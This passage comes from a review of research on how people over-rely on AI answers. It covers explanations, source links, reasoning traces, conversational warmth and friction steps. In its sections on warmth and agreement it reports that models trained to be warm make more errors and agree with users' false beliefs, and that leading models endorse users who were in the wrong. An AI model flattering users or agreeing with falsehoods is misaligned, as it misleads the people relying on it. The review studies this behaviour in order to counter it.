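| No path vs highlighted path | 10 × 10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| No path vs highlighted path | 25 × 25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| No path vs highlighted path | 50 × 50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written path vs highlighted path | 25 × 25 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written path vs highlighted path | 50 × 50 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
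| 1-cent bonus vs 50-cent bonus | 50 × 50 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The highlighted path clearly reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, where it saved the most work. Judging by their size, the coefficients are probably log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation in those mazes were nearly six times as high without the path. A larger bonus also made people more careful.

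In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong recommendation. In the last study, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get a highlighted path. They gave up about 17 more credits for it in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

The written directions show that verifiability alone is not enough to reduce over-reliance. They contained everything needed to check the answer, but following them through a large maze was tedious, and they did no better than showing no path at all. Fok and Weld account for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree that depends on how much effort checking takes.

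These accounts also help explain why the maze results differ from those of Bansal and colleagues. Judging a review is easy without help, while checking a written argument about a logic question takes about as much thought as answering the question. People could easily see when a line went through a maze wall, but Bansal and colleagues gave each wrong answer to the logic questions a plausible supporting argument. Their comparison group also saw confidence scores, so explanations had less to add.

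The maze experiments show that people will use an easy and conclusive check, but not that AI systems can supply one. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed every explanation to expose the AI's error, and they note that real systems do not provide such ideal explanations. For the freelancer, the equivalent would be a tax calculation in which the wrong rate turned blue.

### Explanations and sources from language models

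Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of these explanations and compared them with the effects of links to sources. The researchers gave 308 people factual questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers attributed to a fictional assistant called Theta, and half of these answers were wrong. The researchers had prepared them in 2024 using ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity.

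| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Three source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The top row looks odd because the researchers picked questions whose wrong answers sounded plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which helped them tell the two apart.

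Whether a product should add explanations to its links depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious a missed error would be. Going by these percentages, people would get more questions right with both than with links alone only if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time, and they would also accept more of its mistakes.

Sources can also raise trust when people don't open them. When links were available, participants opened one only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. But for answers without an explanation, adding links raised average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50 on a 7-point scale when Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong. Participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources.

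Opening the links seemed to help. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had no links. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be due to other differences between those who clicked and those who didn't. The links also led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so readers could find the correction. In a product that invents sources or retrieves pages containing the same mistake, links could make people more confident in a wrong answer without helping them correct it.

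Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave people a way to spot the error. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had inconsistent explanations, so other differences between the questions could explain some of this gap. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether inconsistencies would also make people reject right answers.

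### Putting the evidence on the page

People check more when checking is easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, two evidence documents were one click away on the same screen. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The task probably encouraged checking, since people had to choose between using the AI's verdict and asking for more research.

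Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. They distinguished right from wrong much better than participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the tasks were different and every group had the evidence, so it isn't clear how much of the difference was due to the evidence.

In a study by Warren and colleagues, an AI's stated certainty affected people's decisions, but the type of explanation had no significant effect. People used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones, even though both kinds were, by design, equally likely to be right. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts, how confident they were or how much they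 trusted the system.

Explanations did reduce how much people checked. In the group without a real explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Kim and colleagues found that when a right answer came without links, adding an explanation cut the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 71.4% to 28.2%. The argument diagram described in the previous section also led people to open fewer sources. People can therefore rely on a readable explanation instead of using it to check the answer.

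Warren and colleagues hid where the documents came from so that familiar names would not sway participants. Some participants then judged the evidence by whether it contained statistics. A product that quotes passages without naming their publishers could lead its users to rely on equally poor cues.

Another approach is for software to check the claims and show users only the result. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, call their version "provenance density". A panel beside the text shows how many of the text's claims have been verified, for example 5 out of 5, and lists sources. In their experiment, 81 people each read three short texts, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated how factual they were from 0 to 10.

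| Display | False texts | True texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Provenance density | 3.93 | 8.08 |

The effect is large, but the researchers set the display by hand so that it was always correct. The experiment shows that people respond to a correct signal, but it doesn't test whether software can produce one. The design was also incomplete because the panel appeared with only one false text, the one about matcha.

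The researchers tested the software separately. It splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one and computes

$$D = (1-P)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{s} w(s,c)\Bigr)^{\lambda}\right)$$

Here *w* is the weight of source *s* for claim *c*, based on the source's reputation and how well its text matches the claim. *P* measures how often five repeated answers from the model contradict each other, and the tanh function keeps the score between 0 and 1. In a test on 200 answers, 41 of which a stronger model judged false, the full score had an AUC of 0.535, barely better than guessing. The evidence part alone scored 0.470, and the consistency part scored highest, at 0.601.

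One reason is that popular misconceptions have plenty of support online. Another weakness is that the formula adds up the support for all claims without dividing by the number of claims. With the researchers' settings (β = 5 and λ = 1.2), two claims that each have three fully matching, reputable sources give a score of 0.90 if the model's repeated answers agree, however many unsupported claims the text also contains. A panel based on this score would reassure people about texts they ought to check.

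### Visible reasoning

Some products show users a model's reasoning trace, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and many show a summary. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps people spot mistakes. They gave high school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow the science but mostly couldn't solve the problems. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Each group had 25 people.

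| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. Their figures support this better for the arguments written afterwards than for the traces, which raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. But in groups this small, differences of up to about 14 points could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. (A further group, who saw arguments both for and against the answer, accepted the fewest wrong ones, at 46.9%.)

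When people rated a trace as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they judged the answer to be right 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they rated a trace as unhelpful, they judged the answer to be right 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, which tidying up the text could remove. According to the literature review in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (2026), highlighting parts of a model's reasoning can help users recognise right answers but can also make wrong ones more persuasive.

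People find it harder to locate a specific error in a reasoning trace than to sense that something is wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on reasoning that contained deliberate errors and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice because readers tended to assume that a missing step was too obvious to mention. A summary of the reasoning leaves out steps by design, so its readers can't tell whether the model skipped one.

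Full traces have the opposite problem. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people needed more mental effort to read DeepSeek R1's traces than to read summaries or explanations of them. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that traces were long and repetitive. They checked steps against web searches or their own knowledge, and one asked for a tool to flag possible errors. *ReTrace* (2025) displayed traces in a structured, visual form. Its participants could examine the model's strategy and spot redundant steps, whereas with raw traces they mostly looked for the answer and laboriously verified it. On the cost-benefit account, this is the right direction because it reduces the effort of checking. But users who feel able to audit the reasoning may not catch more errors, so a team would need to measure how many they catch.

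A trace may also not accurately describe what the model did. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects the model's computation) from its plausibility (whether it makes sense to people) and its utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer, and others in which models did not always follow the reasoning they wrote. Summarizing a trace can introduce further inaccuracies.

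Users can't see any of this. In the exam experiment, people found the arguments written afterwards the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83.0% of ratings, against 56.5% for the traces). But a different model had written those arguments, so they didn't show how the first model had reached its answer.

How much faithfulness matters depends on the decision. Fok and Weld argue that for a single answer, faithfulness matters less than verifiability, since a valid proof is valid however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more when the user is deciding whether to trust the system with future cases. If a model diagnoses lung cancer because of a mark outside the lung on the scan, the diagnosis may happen to be right, but a doctor who knows the real reason has good grounds to distrust the next one. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would hide that reason.

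### What each display lets a user check

| Display | What the user can check | What the user can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source link | Whether the source exists, who published it and what it says | Everything, if they don't open it |
| Quoted passage | Whether these words support the claim | Missing context, or a source that is itself wrong |
| Inconsistency flag | Whether two statements really conflict | A false answer that the model gives consistently |
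| Self-critique | Whether a particular weakness is real | Weaknesses that the model fails to mention |

A link allows the most complete check but takes the most effort, because the user has to leave the answer and find the relevant part of the page. A quoted passage takes much less effort to check and can be conclusive for a simple fact. Some evidence suggests that specific support helps. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that explanations referring to particular evidence in the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%. A quotation works best with a link, so that readers can see who published it and read the surrounding text.

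An inconsistency flag marks a place where something must be wrong, but often doesn't show which statement to believe. In the Brazil example, simple arithmetic shows that the populations contradict the answer, but a user would still need a source to confirm the populations. Flags that compare several answers from the same model miss errors the model makes every time, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge about their own consistency check.

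Self-critiques, in which the model points out possible problems with its own answer, have the least direct evidence. Warren and colleagues tested similar explanations of uncertainty, which listed the phrases in the evidence that raised or lowered the AI's certainty. Some participants found them contradictory and confusing. A critique is most useful when it points to something the user can look up. The freelancer can't act on "This calculation may contain errors", but she can check "The 20% rate applies only below a certain income" in a few seconds if it appears next to the relevant line from the tax authority's website.

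## Human-like tone, fluency and agreement

A cheerful greeting, a human name, smooth prose or a compliment on the user's idea may raise trust, but unlike a source link or a quoted passage, none of these gives the user anything to check. Wischnewski and colleagues warn that developers could misuse human-like features to make unreliable systems look more reliable.

An unwarranted cue is a feature that raises trust without giving any information about reliability. A designer can find these cues by asking whether a feature would look the same if the answer were wrong. A chatbot that opens its reply to the freelancer with "Great question!" would do so even if it then used the wrong tax rate. Showing the relevant line from the tax authority's website is more useful, because that line would contradict a wrong rate.

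Bayes' rule turns the question into numbers:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

If a system is right 80% of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 before the user sees any cue. A cue multiplies those odds by the share of right answers that have it divided by the share of wrong answers that have it. For a greeting that opens every answer, this ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. If a "matches the source" label appears on 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the ratio is 3, and a labelled answer has odds of 12 to 1, or about a 92% chance of being right. A team can estimate the ratio for any cue by counting how often it appears on right and wrong answers in a sample marked for correctness.

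### Conversational delivery

A chatbot replies to the user's own question, so reading its answer can feel more like talking to someone than reading a page. Researchers call this feeling social presence. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (2024), social presence helped explain why people found information more credible from a conversational agent than as static text. Participants only watched or listened to someone else's exchange, but the paper argues the effect should be stronger when people take part themselves.

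In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a prepared list, received false information and rated its credibility. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The assistant was highly conversational for some participants and much less so for others.

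People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, they pointed to social presence instead, so the reason for the effect is less certain than the effect itself.

The experiment also varied what the screen offered for checking the answer: nothing, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a verification button that people had to click before going on, or an optional verification button. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who saw just the icon. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked, but they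 may already have had doubts. Because every participant received false information, the experiment can't show whether verification also increases trust in right answers, as a good check should.

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people four short health texts in Polish, formatted as a ChatGPT conversation, an online article or a forum post. Two texts were true, and the two false ones promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure don't need drugs. People generally rated the true texts as more credible, but the chatbot and forum formats both raised the credibility of the false ones. Since forum posts come from people, the conversational form that the two formats share may matter more than any special faith in AI. However, forums have their own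 appeal, such as other users' experience, and two false texts are a small sample.

An older experiment found no such effect. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), 606 people read texts in a ChatGPT interface, in a Wikipedia interface or as plain text, and rated them about equally credible in all three formats. The texts covered uncontroversial topics and contained no mistakes. Both results would make sense if conversational delivery mainly adds credibility to claims that people would otherwise doubt. That would be bad for calibration, because people would treat true and false answers more alike.

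### Human-like persona

A name, a face or a human manner of speaking may lead people to judge a system as they would judge a person. Older studies surveyed by Wischnewski and colleagues had mixed results on how this affects trust and reliance. De Visser and colleagues compared a human, an avatar and a computer, and found that people trusted the more human-like agents more. Jensen and colleagues varied the communication style, and their participants thought the more human-like system was more benevolent but did not rely on it more. Christoforakos and colleagues found no effect.

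These studies varied and measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Jensen's result also fits Lee and See's distinction between purpose and performance. A human-like manner may persuade people that a system means well without persuading them that it is good at the task.

Newer evidence is mixed too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dispute and read an AI's reply, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect of its own on trust, on how good people thought the reply was, or on how far they believed they were in the right. But *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser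 more, even though its guidance was worse.

### Warmth

Warmth can change how users react to an answer, and it can also change the answer.

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot whose first answer was wrong half the time. One group saw neutral answers, while the other saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue. Everyone could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

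When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about 2.1 times as high with the warm version as with the neutral one. When it was right, they were about 1.9 times as high, which just missed statistical significance. The two estimates are nearly the same, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, without much effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it did not clearly change how many questions they got right. The chatbots also differed only mildly in how warm they seemed, with people rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7.

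Warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. An optional verification button may therefore mostly serve users who would have checked anyway.

The larger danger may come from how developers make a model warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their meaning or accuracy. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points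 higher on average, though the gap depended on what else the user wrote.

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 points |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

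In one example, a user who was feeling down wrote that they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one apologised for their troubles and agreed.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better, so training alone did not cause the errors. The warm models' shorter answers did not explain the gap either. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, produced smaller and less consistent drops in accuracy. Scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for the smallest model's knowledge score, so a team that ran only those tests could have missed the problem.

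The five models are now old, and a company with a more elaborate training process might avoid the loss of accuracy. But if warmth does make a product less accurate, it misleads users in two ways, since the model is wrong more often and users may agree with it more readily.

### Fluent prose

People who write carefully are often careful about facts too, so readers have some reason to take good prose as a sign of competence. This reasoning fails for language models because they write wrong answers as smoothly as right ones. A claim may also feel true because it is easy to read. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, apparently because it has become easier to process.

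There is little direct evidence on how fluency affects trust. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several explained that the answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". But chatbots differ from search engines in many ways besides fluency. The experiments that showed one text in several formats also can't isolate the effect of fluency, because they kept the wording the same. A product team could test this directly by showing users polished and clumsy versions of the same answers, some right and some wrong, and keeping the length constant because longer answers also raise confidence.

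### Agreement with the user

Agreement from an independent adviser is good evidence. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.8}{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2}\approx 0.90$$

If the AI instead agrees with whatever the user says, the chance stays at 70%. The user sees the same "yes" in both cases and may not know which kind of adviser gave it.

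Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user too much. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions 51% of the time on average. When given statements describing potentially harmful acts, including deception and forgery, the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time on average.

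In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't. After eight rounds of chat, people whose model took their side felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across this experiment and the one on written replies, participants rated the agreeable model 6% to 8% higher for capability and 6% to 9% higher for integrity, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

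Some of that gap in trust may exist because the other model criticized what people had done, which could have made them trust it less. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral model for comparison because they had found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. Personal conflicts also have no agreed right answers, so the results don't show how often people relied on the models too much.

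In another experiment, people gave lower trust ratings to a reply when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but its flattery influenced them just as much. The flattery was also about as influential in a neutral, machine-like style, so changing a sycophantic chatbot's tone won't solve the problem. Product teams have a commercial reason to keep the flattery, since users prefer the agreeable version, although OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable ChatGPT update in 2025.

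A team can test whether an AI would still agree if the user had said the opposite by sending it the same question twice, with opposing opinions attached. If the model endorses both opinions, its agreement gives users no evidence that they are right.

### The case for a friendly style

Chat is easier to use than a list of search results. Yazan and colleagues cite a comparison by Liang and colleagues in which people did equally well with Bing Chat and Bing Search across 24 tasks, but were more satisfied with Bing Chat and put in less effort when using it. This is better evidence for a conversational format than for a warm tone, since a neutral chatbot would save the same clicks.

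Warmth might still reduce under-reliance. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some people rejected right answers because they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot, and the warm version may have persuaded some of them to accept those answers. Whether this helps depends on the user. Suppose warmth doubles the odds of accepting any answer, right or wrong, roughly as that experiment suggests. User A from the first section, who accepted 80% of both right and wrong answers, would get about 77 right answers out of 100 instead of 74. User B, who was good at telling them apart, would drop from 86 to slightly below 86. B would also accept about seven wrong answers instead of four, which could matter a great deal if the questions were about medicines.

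A friendly style is compatible with calibrated trust if the system is warm toward the user and still states each claim with confidence that matches the evidence. The chatbot could tell the freelancer that tax bills are stressful, then say that it couldn't confirm the 20% rate and show her where to look it up. It would need to be just as willing to tell her that her own figure was wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They leave open whether either method can preserve both qualities. A team that changes its chatbot's personality should therefore compare error rates before and after, using messages from sad or mistaken users as well as plain questions.

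## Steps that slow acceptance within a decision

Warmth, fluency and agreement make an answer easier to accept. Designers can deliberately slow acceptance by adding friction, an extra step before the user can see or use the answer. If the step is meant to make the user think, researchers call it a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" help doctors catch mistakes caused by jumping to a conclusion rather than by a lack of knowledge.

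### How friction should work

These steps draw on a theory that distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely think through each AI suggestion and its explanation, and instead form a general rule, such as "it's usually right", and apply it to the next answer. Interrupting people as they decide gives them a chance to think deliberately.

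Suppose the freelancer from the earlier sections asks a chatbot how much tax she owes. Here is what she might do in each common version of these steps.

| Step | What she does |
|---|---|
| Decide first | Enters her own estimate, then sees the chatbot's figure and can change hers |
| Ask for advice | Starts the sum herself and clicks a button if she wants the chatbot's figure |
| Wait | Thinks about the question for a set time before the figure appears |
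| Partial explanation | Sees the income and the allowance, and has to work out which rate applies |
| Answer a question | Says what the figure takes for granted, such as her income band |
| Confirm | Ticks a box saying she has checked the rate before she can copy the figure |

If she has to decide first, ask for the chatbot's figure or wait for it, she has time to form a judgement before the figure can influence her. With a partial explanation, a question or a confirmation, the figure may already be on the screen, and the added step prompts her to test it. Confirmation takes the least effort, because she can tick the box without checking anything. Permission requests from AI agents, covered in a later section, have the same weakness.

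### Buçinca's meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate ingredient that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. In two ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In three forcing designs, people either chose before seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

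| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. On the questions the AI got right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% of the time with forcing (calculated from the averages). Forcing therefore seems to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance.

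The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study gave no sign that deciding first worked better than waiting. Buçinca and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2019) as earlier evidence that delaying an AI's recommendation can improve outcomes. They suggest that people form a hypothesis while they wait and then check whether the explanation supports it. Their own design displayed a message during the delay that the AI was processing the image. A product whose answer is ready can't honestly show that message, but it could invite the user to make an estimate first.

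In the blog post *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, Jessica (2022) proposes using the effect of a simple interruption as a baseline for judging more elaborate features. For example, a team that puts a new kind of explanation behind a button should compare it with an ordinary explanation behind the same button. Otherwise, the team may credit the new explanation with an improvement that came from the interruption.

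When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, but the differences in average ratings were small. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs 2.95 for complexity and the ordinary ones 2.64. They rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, which was not a significant difference.

The paper also reports that forcing mostly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% in the half of participants who scored higher on this trait, and from 50% to 37% in the lower-scoring half, where the drop was not statistically significant. But when the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right ingredient rose by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the higher-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the lower-scoring half. The groups differed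 more on the full task, which also required the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, success on that task rose from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the lower-scoring half.

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a similar pattern among 1,000 students using ChatGPT. Their general willingness to think mattered more than a desire to check a particular claim. A team should therefore look at results separately for different kinds of users, because a step that helps on average might not help every group.

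### Whether the person or the AI goes first

Experts may respond differently to added steps because they already have a way of working. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. Others recorded their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

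Radiologists who made a judgment before seeing the AI's assessment agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed their minds afterward, and they found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first protected them from anchoring on the AI's answer, but it may have made them too attached to their initial judgment.

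The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so agreeing with it less was not clearly an improvement. Radiologists who saw its assessment immediately did slightly better overall, but accepting its mistakes kept the gain small. The timing made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings. The study had only 19 participants and used X-rays chosen because experts had disagreed about them, so the size of these effects in ordinary practice is uncertain.

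Earlier experiments on whether people should decide before seeing the AI's answer also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in an earlier experiment of their own, and they report that Green and Chen found a marginal gain from deciding first. A first judgement helps only if the person is willing to revise it. When the person and the AI disagree, a product could therefore point to the exact finding in dispute or offer to send the case to a colleague.

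### Questions about the AI's plan

A long report or essay has no single answer to accept or reject. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (January 2026) tested forcing functions on the plans that an AI writes before it drafts a text. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. They planted an error in three of the plans to see whether people would notice, and the drafts carried the same errors.

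One group picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions over-relied significantly less than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly less than the control group. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance most effectively. In a further analysis that adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the odds of judging the plan and draft correctly were about half as high with the assumptions question as in the control group. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that either question is better than a "Proceed" button.

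People who answered both questions found them more helpful than people who answered only one, but they did not over-rely significantly less. This is a reason not to add more questions. A team that asked only which version users found helpful might have chosen the longest one, with no measurable further reduction in over-reliance.

Ghosh and colleagues also review research on partial explanations, including work by de Jong and colleagues (2025), and report that withholding part of the AI's reasoning can reduce over-reliance. This works only if users can supply the missing part, which the freelancer can't do unless she knows where to find tax rates.

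*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes a gentler approach, an interface that shows writers how much of their text resembles the AI's suggestion. In a test with four people, the interface seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing, but the test did not measure whether they caught more errors.

An AI system can also ask questions without ever giving an answer. Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026), in *Trust by Design*, describe CASELy, a chatbot that helps students reflect on difficult situations at university. It asks one question at a time, based on what the student has written, and does not give advice. This is a Socratic dialogue, in which questions lead people to examine their own views.

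Three of the four participants in their pilot used the dialogue. They rated their experience more highly than the fourth did, but the pilot did not measure reliance. One participant reported that the chatbot told users they were thinking correctly whether or not they were. The paper presents this comment as evidence that the system avoids inflating confidence, but it sounds more like the unconditional agreement described in the previous section. Asking questions instead of giving advice does not by itself prevent sycophancy.

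### Cognitive surrender

A pause gives people time to think, but it may not motivate them to. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested both time and motivation in experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They call adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender."

Participants solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

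In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with access were also more confident than those without, at 77% against 65%.

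The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the 80% figure, which covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. The 80% also includes wrong answers that the chatbot didn't cause, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Accepting a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone didn't think about it.

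In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while those without a time limit followed 74.6%. Unlimited time was not enough to make most people reject a wrong answer. However, in an analysis of all three experiments, people under time pressure were less likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one.

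In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right.

| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No payment for accuracy or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

People in the second row accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so they became better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more suspicious. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the money and how much from the feedback. Most products can't pay users to be careful, and often can't tell them immediately whether an answer was right. A team can still make the consequences visible, for example by reminding the freelancer that she is about to put the figure on a tax return.

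### Objections and replies

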